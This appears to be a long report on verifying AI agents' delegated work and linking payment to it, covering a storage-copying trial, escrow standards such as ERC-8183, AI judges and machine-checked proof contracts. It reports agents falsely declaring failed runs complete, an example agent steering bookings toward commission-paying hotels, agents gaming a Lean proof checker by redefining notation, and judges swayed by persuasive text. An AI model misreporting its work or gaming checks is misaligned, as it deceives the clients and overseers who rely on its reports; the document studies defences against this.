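All 56 ordinary copying runs eventually met the condition, but only 27 did so at the first attempt. The other 29 were late, with 16 succeeding after the system ran the agent again and 13 after it checked again. A delegator who pays only for work completed on time would owe 27 fees, while one who pays for eventual completion would owe 56. The contract has to specify which rule applies, and could set a lower fee for late work.

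Choosing the right form of recovery mattered. Waiting alone would have completed at most 40 of the 56, because a file never arrives if nobody has requested the copy. Rerunning the agent every time would have repeated work unnecessarily in 13 of them.

When repeating an action would do harm, Mansoor and colleagues allow a retry only after a check confirms that the first attempt had no effect. They also give each operation a key, so that services that support keys can recognise and ignore repeated requests. In simulations where the agent had to send a new customer exactly one welcome message, or record an invoice, this approach greatly reduced duplicates and changed the success rate little. If a service does not support keys, a duplicate is still possible when the first request takes effect just after the check.

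### What the gate costs

Billing records were available for two of the seven models, and the gate raised spending on them by 5% to 17%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average cost of an ordinary copying run rose from 19.7 cents to 23 cents. The verifier used about a third of one processor core to monitor 100 contracts at once.

These figures leave out the cost of writing the templates, which is probably the main expense. A template that takes an engineer two days at $800 a day adds $32 to each task over 50 uses but only 1.6 cents over 100,000, so this kind of contract suits repetitive work.

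### Telling the agent the condition

The original request did not give the agent the full contract. In a separate comparison on a single day, 56 runs used that request and another 56 used a version that added the exact target, the condition, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking until success or timeout.

| | Original request | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that missed the condition | 23 | 8 |
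| Copies sent to the wrong target | 10 | 0 |
| Runs with no copy requested | 11 | 5 |
| Missed runs that the agent reported as complete | 23 | 6 |

Sharing the contract prevented about two-thirds of the failures, at almost no cost. This fits the conclusion in *Finding the Right Fit* that an agent's own checking cannot replace giving it the criterion. But agents reported six of the eight remaining failures as complete, so a delegator also needs the independent check.

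Telling the agent the condition is less risky here than showing an agent the software tests it must pass. Copying the file is probably the easiest way to put the right number of bytes at site B, but an agent can often pass a visible test without solving the underlying problem.

### Limits of the trial

The condition for copying covers only the number of bytes, not their contents. The machine at M.I.T. that swapped pairs of bytes in memory would have passed, because swapping bytes does not change a file's length. A checksum would catch this, but someone has to include it in the condition and the service has to provide it.

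Side effects also need their own conditions. An agent that copied the right file but also filled site B with unwanted copies could still meet the byte-count condition. Orzechowski and colleagues separately limited which tools the agents could use. The system blocked 117 attempts to use other tools, including 64 to use an operation that could place files another way.

The study covers one service, one kind of artificial fault and two tasks with fixed templates. In another test, an AI model correctly reconstructed the contract from the user's request in all 112 cases, but those requests came from the same templates. Turning an open-ended request into a sound condition remains a separate problem. The trial also assumes that agents make mistakes but do not try to cheat the verifier. Protecting against cheating requires stronger guarantees.

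An operator wrote every condition. In a commercial contract, that operator might work for the delegator or the vendor, and either would have a financial interest in the verdict. One remedy is for the contract to require the operator to keep the readings so that both sides can recalculate the verdict. The researchers published their recordings and code, so anyone can regenerate the trial's results in seconds without access to the storage service.

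### A gate that checks the evidence file

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes an earlier gate that covers a wider range of work. When an agent proposes that a task is complete, the system assembles a structured record of the claim and its evidence. A verifier that cannot alter the work then checks eleven conditions, all of which must hold for the claim to pass. These include that the evidence is strong enough, that somebody is responsible for the task, and that no known obstacle remains.

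The verifier in the storage trial reads the storage sites, while Nguyen and Tran's verifier reads a record of the work. An agent that mistook a folder's size for a file's size could put the wrong number in that record, and whether the verifier caught the mistake would depend on how closely it examined the evidence.

The reported results don't show how well this gate works. It admitted 1,791 of 1,800 claims with a known outcome, or 99.5%, but nobody established how many of its decisions were correct. All but 39 of the recorded events came from one reporting source. Only 17 came from production use, and the gate blocked eight of those. Nguyen and Tran state these limits themselves, and they don't compare the system with one that lacks the gate.

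The trial also included a rule-based adviser that could not block anything. It flagged 518 cases as risky, and only two of the warnings proved correct. If the adviser had controlled payment, hundreds of false alarms would have delayed vendors' money.

### Which work leaves a state that a program can read

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) divides computer tasks into three kinds. In the first, code can access the whole result, such as the cells of a saved spreadsheet. The second is mostly the same but includes a visual step. In the third, such as editing an image or laying out a page, the result is the appearance. Reading stored data helps least with appearance, but it can reveal what a screen hides. For example, a spreadsheet may display the right total whether the cell contains a formula or a typed number.

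Business software often makes its records easy to query. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), programs checked agents' work by querying the records of three business systems directly. Each check ran both before the agent started and after it finished, so that a task could not pass if the agent did nothing. A vendor that charges for each subscription its agent cancels could use the same method to exclude subscriptions that had already lapsed.

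When a task only required the agent to find information, there were no changed records to check, so the checker had to compare the answer in the agent's final message with the correct one.

| Work | What a program can read | What the check also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a file | Its size at the target site | A checksum of the original |
| Updating business records | The records before and after | The expected values |
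| Looking up information | Only the agent's answer | The correct answer, from another source |
| Completing a spreadsheet | The saved numbers and formulas | The expected numbers |
| Editing an image | Whether the file exists and opens | Someone to look at it |

The expected values are often the hardest part to supply. Yang, Jian and colleagues built a checker that receives only the user's request and access to the computer, with no account from the agent and no expected values. It worked well when something was missing. In one case, it found that an agent had saved only eight of 14 calendar events where they belonged. But in a set of 108 tasks, it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, mostly because the saved values were wrong and it could not work out the right ones. That count excludes any tasks the agent corrected fully after a rejection, so it understates how much the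 checker helped.

In the storage trial, the operator knew the file's size before the agent began. A delegator who asks an agent to calculate something usually doesn't know the answer, so the verifier has to work it out again from the sources, which can take nearly as much effort as the original task. The checker in *StateAct* went back to the original records for every lead in a list of 40 sales leads and found that the agent had taken one lead's status from a record that a newer email had replaced.

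## Payment held in escrow until an evaluator approves

Escrow holds back the vendor's payment, whereas the gate in the storage trial held back an agent's completion report. The delegator deposits the fee with a third party, which pays the vendor if the work meets the agreed condition and otherwise returns the fee. The Google DeepMind framework also uses escrow. On a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers maintain jointly, the third party can be a smart contract, which is a program that pays out by fixed rules.

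*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026), which is still a draft, proposes a standard escrow contract for agents' jobs on the Ethereum blockchain. Its three roles are the client (the delegator), the provider (the vendor or its agent) and the evaluator (the verifier).

### From deposit to payment

Suppose a firm offers $100 for a translation of a product manual.

1. The client creates the job with a description, an expiry time and a named evaluator. The job is now "Open", and the client can still cancel it.
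2. The two sides agree on the price, and the client deposits $100. The job is "Funded", and the client can no longer withdraw the money.
3. The provider translates the manual and sends the contract a short reference to the file. The job is "Submitted".
4. If the evaluator approves, the contract pays the provider and the job is "Completed". If the evaluator rejects the work, the contract refunds the client and the job is "Rejected".
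5. If the evaluator has done neither by the expiry time, anyone can trigger a refund. The job is then "Expired".

| Question | Can the contract check it? |
|---|---|
| Has the client deposited the fee? | Yes, because the contract holds it |
| Did the named provider submit something? | Yes, from the digital signature |
| Has the expiry time passed? | Yes |
| Did the named evaluator approve? | Yes, from the digital signature |
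| Is the translation accurate? | No |

The contract stores the job description but never interprets it. The reference to the work can be a hash, a tamper-resistant checksum that would show whether anyone had changed the file later, but not whether the work, such as a translation, was good.

A smart contract can use only information on the blockchain, so it relies on an oracle, here the evaluator, to report what happened elsewhere. The contract can verify who sent the report but not whether it is true, which is known as the oracle problem. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator "can complete or reject arbitrarily", and their standard provides no way to appeal the decision.

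*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a study of the infrastructure for agent markets, ran the escrow contract on a private copy of Ethereum. Each job was to compute the hash of a document, so a program could recompute the right answer.

| Who decides | Wrong answers paid, of 12 | Correct answers paid, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator alone | 12 | 8 |
| A checking program that only the evaluator can start | 0 | 8 |
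| The same program, which the provider can also start | 0 | 16 |

The researchers scripted the evaluator's mistakes and silences, so the table shows what the contract allows, not how often evaluators fail. ERC-8183 permits the third arrangement because the evaluator can be a smart contract. But running the check on the blockchain used 3 to 21 times as much computation as a simple approval. There is also no smart contract that can check a translation.

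### When the evaluator says nothing

Under ERC-8183, the client gets a refund if the evaluator doesn't respond before the job expires. Many software contracts instead treat silence as acceptance. The standard also lets the client act as evaluator, so a client could receive the translation, wait for the job to expire and take back the $100. A provider should therefore insist on an independent evaluator and an expiry time that leaves room for delays.

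The published code lets the evaluator approve work after the expiry time, even if the work was submitted late, as long as nobody has claimed the refund. Payment can then depend on whether the approval or the refund claim reaches the blockchain first.

A provider can also lose its fee because of formatting. When Sun, Xiong and colleagues had eight AI models do hashing jobs, the models obtained the right hash in all 64 attempts, but nine final answers broke the required format. Under strict rules, those nine jobs would have expired without payment.

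### What the evaluator stands to gain

The published code can pay the evaluator a percentage of the budget, but only on approval. With a 5% fee, the evaluator of the translation would earn $5 for approving it and nothing for rejecting it. The standard doesn't require this fee. The flat payment suggested earlier for human reviewers would remove the bias toward approval.

The parties also have to trust whoever runs the contract. In the published code, an administrator can raise the platform's fee to as much as the entire budget while a job is under way, or replace the program.

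The evaluator may also collude with one of the parties. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) warns that a provider could bribe the evaluator, secretly operate it, or flood the pool of evaluators with fake identities. Under ERC-8183, the client names the evaluator, so the provider faces a similar risk from an evaluator that works for the client.

A deposit that the evaluator loses for a false approval makes bribery more expensive. In the model of Sun, Xiong and colleagues, buying approvals doesn't pay if

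b > g/(t·s)

Deposits deter bribery when b > g/(ts), where b is each evaluator's deposit, g is the briber's gain, t is the number of approvals needed, and s is the chance that an evaluator loses the deposit for a false approval. If the gain is $100 and s is 20%, a single evaluator needs a deposit of more than $500. If the contract requires three approvals, each evaluator needs more than $167. For subjective work, it may be impossible to prove that an approval was false. Then s is close to zero, and no practical deposit is large enough.

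A participant in the *ERC-8183* forum proposes combining deposits with random assignment of evaluators so that the client can't choose a friendly one, though neither measure prevents honest mistakes.

### Reputation and validation registries

For valuable jobs, Crapis and colleagues recommend deposits or a reputation system such as ERC-8004. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed this companion standard in August 2025, and it is also still a draft. It consists of three public registries:

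- The identity registry gives each agent an entry with a description and contact details.
- The reputation registry collects feedback from clients.
- The validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work, with scores from 0 to 100.

A validator might rerun the job, check a cryptographic proof or judge the work directly. An ERC-8183 evaluator could then read the validator's score before releasing payment. This helps if the validator is more reliable than the evaluator, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the validator. A later version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* has the agent's owner choose the validator and leaves validators' rewards and penalties to other systems.

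Use has fallen well short of the design. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined activity on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May. Of the 173,473 registered agents they found, only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service. None of the three blockchains had a working validation registry. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites another study that found early adoption "registration-heavy but operationally shallow".

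The reputation scores are also unreliable. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts, and found payments that could support at most 5.1% of the feedback. The registry accepts ratings of almost any size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut that average to zero. Posting a rating typically cost less than six cents. The standard warns against using unfiltered averages, but a client that counts only trusted reviewers needs a way to identify them.

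If each completed job is recorded as a point in the provider's favour, as Crapis and colleagues recommend, an evaluator who approves bad work would also improve the provider's reputation. That reputation can then attract larger jobs. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes the link between an agent's ability to win tasks and the money that clients entrust to it. An owner can also sell an agent's identity, and its ratings transfer to the buyer.

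Researchers have counted registrations, ratings and payments, but nobody appears to have published a count of completed ERC-8183 jobs, so it is unclear how much real work has been paid for through the standard.

### Accepting work unless someone objects

Having an evaluator examine every job is expensive. Under optimistic acceptance, the provider submits the work with a deposit, known as a bond, and the contract pays if nobody objects within a challenge window. A challenger must also post a bond, and whoever loses the dispute forfeits theirs.

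Under ERC-8183, a smart contract can act as evaluator and approve any job that nobody challenges within a set window. An unchallenged job would then lead to payment instead of a refund, provided the window closes before the job expires. The window also has to be long enough for faults to appear.

Disputes over computations can be settled mechanically. In the *ERC-8004* forum, the developers of AgentChain say their system narrows a disagreement about four billion steps to a single step in 11 rounds. By their account, each round divides the disputed steps into eight parts and finds the first part where the two sides differ. The method works only if rerunning the job gives exactly the same result.

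A translation would need a panel of evaluators. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, selects jurors in proportion to their deposits, so nobody gains influence by splitting one deposit among several fake identities. A wealthy participant can still gain influence by depositing more.

### When a challenge is worth making

Suppose the client suspects that the $100 translation is bad. Let G be the gain from winning a challenge, B the bond lost in a defeat, k the cost of the dispute either way, and w the chance of winning. A challenge pays on average when

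w·G − (1 − w)·B − k > 0, or w > (B + k)/(G + B)

With G = $100, B = $50 and k = $10, the client should challenge only if its chance of winning is above 40% (60/150). The next table keeps the dispute cost at $10 and sets the bond at half the gain.

| Gain from winning | Challenger's bond | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $500 | More than 34% |
| $100 | $50 | More than 40% |
| $20 | $10 | More than 67% |
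| $10 | $5 | No challenge pays |
| $5 | $2.50 | No challenge pays |

A challenger cannot profit from a dispute that costs at least as much as they can win, however strong the evidence. For a 99-cent customer-service conversation, even a $1 dispute would be too expensive. A provider who knows this can submit poor work on small tasks with little fear of a challenge.

Lowering the challenger's bond helps a little. With no bond, a client needs only a 10% chance of winning to justify challenging a $100 job, but clients could then delay payment with weak complaints at little risk.

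A better incentive is to give a successful challenger the provider's bond. If that bond is $50, the client's gain from winning the translation dispute rises to $150, and the chance of winning needed to justify a challenge falls to 30%. The same approach could make a $5 task worth disputing. With a provider's bond of $45 and a challenger's bond of $2.50, the client would need only a 24% chance of winning. But a provider with 1,000 such tasks awaiting acceptance would have $45,000 tied up in bonds.

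### The verifier's dilemma

Someone has to check the work before challenging it. Suppose checking a translation costs $2, and a challenger who finds a fault wins 90% of the time. With the original figures, a justified challenge earns an average of $75 (0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $50 − $10), so checking is profitable only if more than about 2.7% of translations are bad. If honest providers keep the rate below that, checkers lose money and stop, which makes cheating safe again. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. It undermines optimistic acceptance, since bad work may go unchallenged because nobody checked it.

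*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) proposes a way to motivate verifiers in TrueBit, a system that performs large computations for smart contracts. In about one of every thousand tasks, TrueBit makes the party doing the computation submit a wrong answer, and a verifier who reports this forced error wins a jackpot. Verifiers can't tell in advance which tasks contain a forced error, so they have a reason to check them all.

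If a check costs $2, the jackpot has to be at least $2,000 for a verifier to break even. That averages $2 a task, so the system still pays the full cost of checking, but through a lottery. The size of the jackpot also limits how large a task verifiers will check. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) suggests giving the same task to several solvers and starting a dispute if their answers differ. Each solver has to submit an answer, so none can simply skip the work.

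Both methods are harder to use for agents' work. Two good translations will differ, so disagreement doesn't reveal an error. Forced errors resemble the defects planted in file reviews, and would take just as much work to create and remove.

### AI judges as oracles

For work that no program can recompute, an AI judge is cheaper than a human panel. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose using one as the oracle, which would compare the output with the contract's requirements and return a pass or fail for the smart contract to act on. They say independent bodies should supply the judges, test them strictly and protect them from manipulation. For high-stakes tasks, they would also require the agent to post a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence.

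The escrow does not correct a judge's mistakes. Sun, Xiong and colleagues had 14 models judge 120 existing answers to users' requests, then fed the verdicts of individual models and two small panels into ERC-8183 escrow. According to human ratings, 72 of the answers fell below the required standard and 48 met it. One model approved 19 of the 72 bad answers and withheld approval from 19 of the 48 good ones. The contract followed the verdict in all 3,840 settlements.

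Some judges gave no usable verdict because they ran out of tokens or used the wrong format. Under strict reading rules, this caused 232 refunds at expiry. Reading the same outputs more leniently changed 91 of those refunds into 67 payments and 24 rejections, but 40 of the 67 payments were for substandard answers. The parties should therefore agree in advance how the software will read verdicts, and send unreadable ones to another judge instead of letting the job expire.

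Larger deposits make it more expensive to bribe a judge, but they don't make it harder to fool one with persuasive text in the submitted work. Any appeal to a person should therefore come before the money leaves escrow.

### What x402 and AP2 establish

Two widely discussed payment protocols do even less to verify delivery. With x402, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, an agent pays for a web request by signing a payment authorisation, which an intermediary typically submits to the blockchain. Google's AP2 uses signed "mandates" to show that the buyer authorised a purchase.

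Sun, Xiong and colleagues assessed the specifications of both and found neither a test of whether the work meets the requirements nor a service for accepting it. x402's second version does describe an escrow option, and its records can include signed statements of delivery, but a signed statement, like a completion certificate, can still be false. According to the April survey of agent security, AP2 supports escrow that pays out once both parties confirm completion. The buyer would still have to decide whether to confirm.

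Whether payment comes before or after the work determines who bears the risk. In tests of x402's default order, the service completed two requests without being paid because the payments were deliberately timed to fail. Paying first prevented this, but in two other cases the buyer paid and the service failed. An x402 payment record is therefore evidence only that money moved.

Sometimes a payment is not even evidence of a real sale. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) describes networks in which one treasury funds many agents' wallets, the wallets pay a central account, and that account sends the money back to the treasury. This could be fake trading or a platform's internal bookkeeping, but the payments don't show independent demand in either case.

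## Machine-checked proof as the condition of payment

Escrow that pays on an evaluator's approval is only as reliable as the evaluator. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes releasing the money when the agent supplies a mathematical proof that the agreed work is complete. A program checks the proof, and the client doesn't have to approve the payment. The agent must also supply a proof before every other action it takes, which protects the client during the work too.

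### What a machine-checked proof is

A machine-checked proof is an argument written in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. People write these proofs with programs called proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a programmer can use one to state what code should do and prove that it always does so, even in cases nobody thought to test.

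Finding a proof can require a long search through ideas that lead nowhere. Checking one is much easier, because the finished proof lists its steps and the checker only has to confirm each one. Similarly, a Sudoku may take half an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. A reader can accept the proof without reading those lines if they trust the checker and confirm that the proof ends with the right theorem. Confirming this is easy because the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The same check would be harder for a task like planning a holiday, because it is much harder to state exactly what someone wants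 from a holiday.

### A contract for a three-night trip

In the main example of Ciliberto and colleagues, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has these terms:

- Budget: the agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- Hotels: every hotel it books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The rating comes from an "expert", here an AI model and prompt that both sides fix when they sign.
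- Passport: the agent may send it only to the consulate.
- Fee: €300 sits in escrow, separate from the travel budget. The agency receives it once all three nights are booked and the visa is granted. The family gets it back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

The first three terms are constraints that must hold at every moment:

B(x) ⟺ x.spent ≤ 2000 ∧ x.discl ⊆ {consulate} ∧ ∀(h, n, m) ∈ x.booked: x.rating(h) ≥ 7

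Here x is the record of the task so far, and h, n and m are the hotel, night and amount of a booking. In words, the money committed is at most €2,000, nobody except the consulate has received the passport, and every hotel booked has a recorded rating of at least 7.

The goal has to hold only when the agency claims its fee:

Goal(x) ⟺ (∀n ∈ {1, 2, 3}: ∃h, m: (h, n, m) ∈ x.booked) ∧ x.visa = granted

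In words, each of the three nights has a booking at some hotel for some amount, and the consulate has granted the visa.

### What the agent has to prove

The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock, an isolated environment that holds the escrow and the passport. The agent can reach the outside world only through the tools listed in the contract, and it must attach a proof to each request to use one. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. The core of that statement is:

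∀s′: D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)

D models the tool by describing every state s′ that could arise if the tool starts from state s with input i, and C stands for the contract's constraints. The agent must prove that the constraints will hold whatever happens during the call. Because it can't see everything, the proof must cover every state that fits what it can see. Conditions may also change while the agent prepares the proof, so the proof must allow for a set number of rounds of change.

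The agent must also prove that the model lists at least one outcome for the call. Otherwise the agent could make a call for which the model lists none, and "every outcome is acceptable" would be true only because there were no outcomes to check.

For a booking, the budget part is simple arithmetic. If the agent has already committed b euros and the new booking can cost at most q, it must prove that b + q ≤ 2000. With proofs, the agent can follow any plan that fits the budget. A simpler cap of €600 a night would also keep the total under €2,000, but as Ciliberto and colleagues point out, it would refuse a plan with one night at €900 and two at €500, which costs only €1,900.

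### An early claim and a later one

The paper illustrates the contract with a session in which the agency's agent tries to serve its own side:

| The agent's request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Refused | The hotel has no recorded rating of 7 or more |
| Rate the Belvedere | Rated 5 | The expert's verdict |
| Rate the Belvedere again | Rated 5 | The recorded rating stands |
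| Rate the Hotel Aurora, then book it for €900 | Booked | The expert rates it 8, and €900 is within budget |
| Send the passport to an address given in an email | Refused | The address is not the consulate's |
| Claim the fee | Refused | The visa is still pending |
| Claim the fee after the consulate grants the visa | €300 paid | All three nights are booked and the visa is granted |

The early claim failed because the goal was false, and a sound checker doesn't accept a proof of a false statement. The later claim succeeded, and the Airlock released the money without asking the family. A client who has received the work therefore can't withhold the fee by refusing to approve the work. The Airlock also didn't need to detect the agency's conflict of interest or the fraudulent email, because both led to requests that the agent couldn't justify.

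An ordinary program could have verified this claim by checking for three bookings and a granted visa, much as the verifier in the storage trial checked for the right number of bytes. Proofs are more useful during the work, when the agent has to act but can't predict how a hotel or payment service will respond.

### Two guarantees and their assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove two main results. The commitment theorem states that once the contract has started, its constraints hold at every instant until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. According to the completion theorem, a contract can end in only one of three ways:

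- Void: the starting conditions did not hold, and the agent never acted.
- Settled: the agreed payment procedure ran, and the goal held when it began.
- Terminated: the Airlock found a reason to stop, such as an approaching deadline, and ran the agreed procedure, such as a refund.

If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock begins settlement or termination by then. To carry these results from the Airlock's records to the real world, the paper needs seven assumptions:

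| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets the agent "prove" that a pending visa has been granted |
| The tool models include every possible effect | A booking carries a fee that the model omits |
| The Airlock starts and supervises the contract correctly | It begins before the escrow has arrived |
| The Airlock runs exactly the call that the proof covers | It checks a €90 booking but makes a €900 one |
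| The records match the world | A room appears as booked after the hotel has cancelled it |
| The formal terms express the protection and outcome the parties want | The terms omit something the family needs |
| The agent is isolated | The agent emails the passport without using the contract's tools |

None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent, so the parties can examine the system once and use it with any agent, which is the design's main attraction.

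Much of the protection comes from isolating the agent. The paper suggests a sandbox with no network access, except possibly to the company that runs the agent's model. That company would then receive whatever the agent reads, so the contract has to either treat the company as a permitted recipient or require the model to run somewhere more private.

Even a sound checker can approve the wrong statement. The paper cites a case in which agents exploited a Lean submission system by changing its notation. If an agent can redefine the claim "the visa has been granted" as "true", it can supply a valid but worthless proof. *SafeVerify*, a tool for checking Lean submissions, addresses this by comparing the submitted file with a separate specification and guarding against extra axioms, which are statements a proof may assume without justification. TheoremMarketplace, which uses SafeVerify, pays bounties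 for proofs through smart contracts.

The guarantees don't ensure that the work gets done or that the agency is paid promptly. If the agency's agent arranges the whole trip but can't construct the final proof in time, the Airlock refunds the family. An agency should test its agent on the settlement proof before signing, because under this contract it bears the risk of a failed proof.

### What has been built

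The researchers published their Lean definitions and proofs with code for an implementation. Lean's checker accepts the definitions and proofs, which is strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions. It doesn't show that the assumptions would hold for a real hotel, payment provider or sandbox.

The paper reports no trial with real clients or paid work. Nobody has measured whether people can write these contracts correctly, how often agents find the necessary proofs in time, or what the process costs. Ciliberto and colleagues want future tests to measure completed tasks and rejected calls as well as violations, because a system that rejected every call would never break a constraint.

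The design also covers only one agent under one contract. Subcontracting is left to a second paper, so the design does not show how a client can tell whether its contractor checked a subcontractor's work.

They expect reusable modules to reduce the work. A payment module, for instance, would include its tools, models and existing proofs, so each new contract could set a different budget without anyone having to rebuild them. But someone would still have to check that the modules work together and that each service meets the conditions its proofs depend on.

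### An expert whose verdict counts as truth

No formula can express whether a hotel suits a particular family, so the contract uses the expert's rating instead. The proof shows only that the recorded rating is at least 7, so the hotel may still be poor. A hotel can write its description to impress the model, just as confident wording influenced the AI judges discussed earlier.

Recording each rating stops the agent from asking about the same hotel until it gets a better answer, but the agent can still try many hotels. Suppose the expert wrongly gives 5% of poor hotels a passing score, and the agency has twenty poor partner hotels that pay commission. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). The agent can then book that hotel and prove, correctly, that the booking meets the contract.

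The parties could limit how many hotels the agent may submit and test the expert on misleading descriptions before they sign. They could also have a person give the ratings, an option in the paper, but this brings back the cost of human review.

### Records that misstate the world

The goal formula refers to the Airlock's record of bookings, which can be authentic but still misleading. For example, a booking service may send a genuine confirmation for a room that the hotel later cancels. The Airlock can verify who sent the confirmation, but it can't make the hotel keep the room.

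To fix this, the paper defines exactly what each entry means. "The service confirmed this room on Monday" stays true after a cancellation, but "the hotel is holding this room" may not. If payment depends on the room still being held, the contract must also assume that the hotel will honour its confirmations until a stated expiry time, and the Airlock must check that this time hasn't passed when settlement begins. Even then, the guarantee covers only the moment of settlement, so the agency will already have the €300 if the hotel cancels the next day.

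Payments need similar care because a merchant may charge the account before the Airlock receives a reply. The paper's payment ledger therefore records the maximum charge before sending the instruction. For each payment j, it relies on this chain:

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ

Here aⱼ is the amount actually charged, uⱼ is the limit given to the payment provider, and rⱼ is the amount reserved in the ledger. If the reservations total at most €2,000, so do the charges. The first inequality depends on the payment provider enforcing that limit, which the Airlock cannot prove. The paper therefore recommends that the parties record each remaining assumption, who answers for it, and what happens if it fails.

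### The specification gap

Even if every record is accurate, the terms may omit something the family cares about. The goal formula allows a different hotel each night and doesn't restrict their location, so the agency would earn its fee even if it booked rooms in three distant cities. The constraints also don't require cancellable rooms. If the consulate refuses the visa after the agent has booked all three nights, the family gets its €300 back but could still owe the hotels up to €2,000.

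Adding clauses would fix both problems, but *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why no list of clauses is likely to be complete. Its example is a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The promise looks complete, but the parties probably didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

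Economists and legal scholars give several explanations for why contracts have gaps. People fail to imagine every situation, and thinking through and drafting more terms costs money. Some facts can't be described clearly, or a court can't verify them at a reasonable cost. Parties may also leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or want a third party to settle the question if it arises.

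Human contracts still work because law and custom fill many of the gaps. A judge can decide that an order for peas means edible peas. The Airlock enforces only the formula, and because it pays without the client's approval, there is one less chance for someone to notice what the formula left out. The family might still sue the agency under ordinary contract law, but they would have to recover money the agency already has.

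Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest AI "formalizers" that would translate the parties' wishes into clauses, explain them in ordinary language, and search for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but nobody wants. A formalizer might show the family the three-city trip before they sign. The paper doesn't test this idea. Until someone does, a cautious client could add a short period for objections before the fee leaves escrow. The agency would then need protection, such as an independent arbitrator, against bad-faith objections.

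### Proving that delivered software works

Formal verification uses machine-checked proof to show that a program has a stated property, so it could replace some acceptance tests.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a joint project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see whether any make it fail (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

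According to a Russian account, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq to prove them, and in the process found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the library libexpat, could make a program write past the end of its allotted memory.

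EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits of the guarantee:

- Scope: the proofs cover 239 test entry points, which are particular ways of calling the libraries.
- Inputs: each input must be smaller than 64 MB. That still allows a number of possible inputs with more than 150 million digits, far too many to test one by one.
- Environment: the proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V chips, running in a mathematical model of the chip and the Linux operating system.
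- Property: the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code).

A customer who runs the same library on an ordinary server probably uses an x86 chip, so these RISC-V proofs of compiled code wouldn't apply. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover a complete run of a Linux program on x86. Like the RISC-V proofs, it applies to the compiled program, so the customer doesn't have to trust the compiler.

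A program can meet all these conditions and still do the wrong thing. The online shop's faulty delivery rule, which gave free delivery on a $49.50 order, would never crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. But if the shop added an assertion that delivery is free only on orders of at least $50, no one could prove that the faulty code never fails an assertion.

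Proving that software does its whole job is easier when someone has already defined it precisely. OpenNET reports that the project also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published format standard. A firm that commissions a system for processing invoices usually has no comparable document. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the verification company Runtime Verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck.

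*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) adds that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A contract that only requires verified software therefore lets the vendor prove something easy. The contract should name the property to be proved, the parts of the program covered, the permitted inputs and the type of computer. The customer needs separate terms for readable code, which a proof of correct behaviour doesn't address.

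### Proving that a program or model ran

A vendor can also prove that a particular program or AI model produced a particular output. It can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that keeps private data hidden, or attested hardware, in which a processor signs a statement identifying the software it is running. The parties to the travel contract use attestation to confirm that the Airlock is running the agreed software before they give it the passport and the money.

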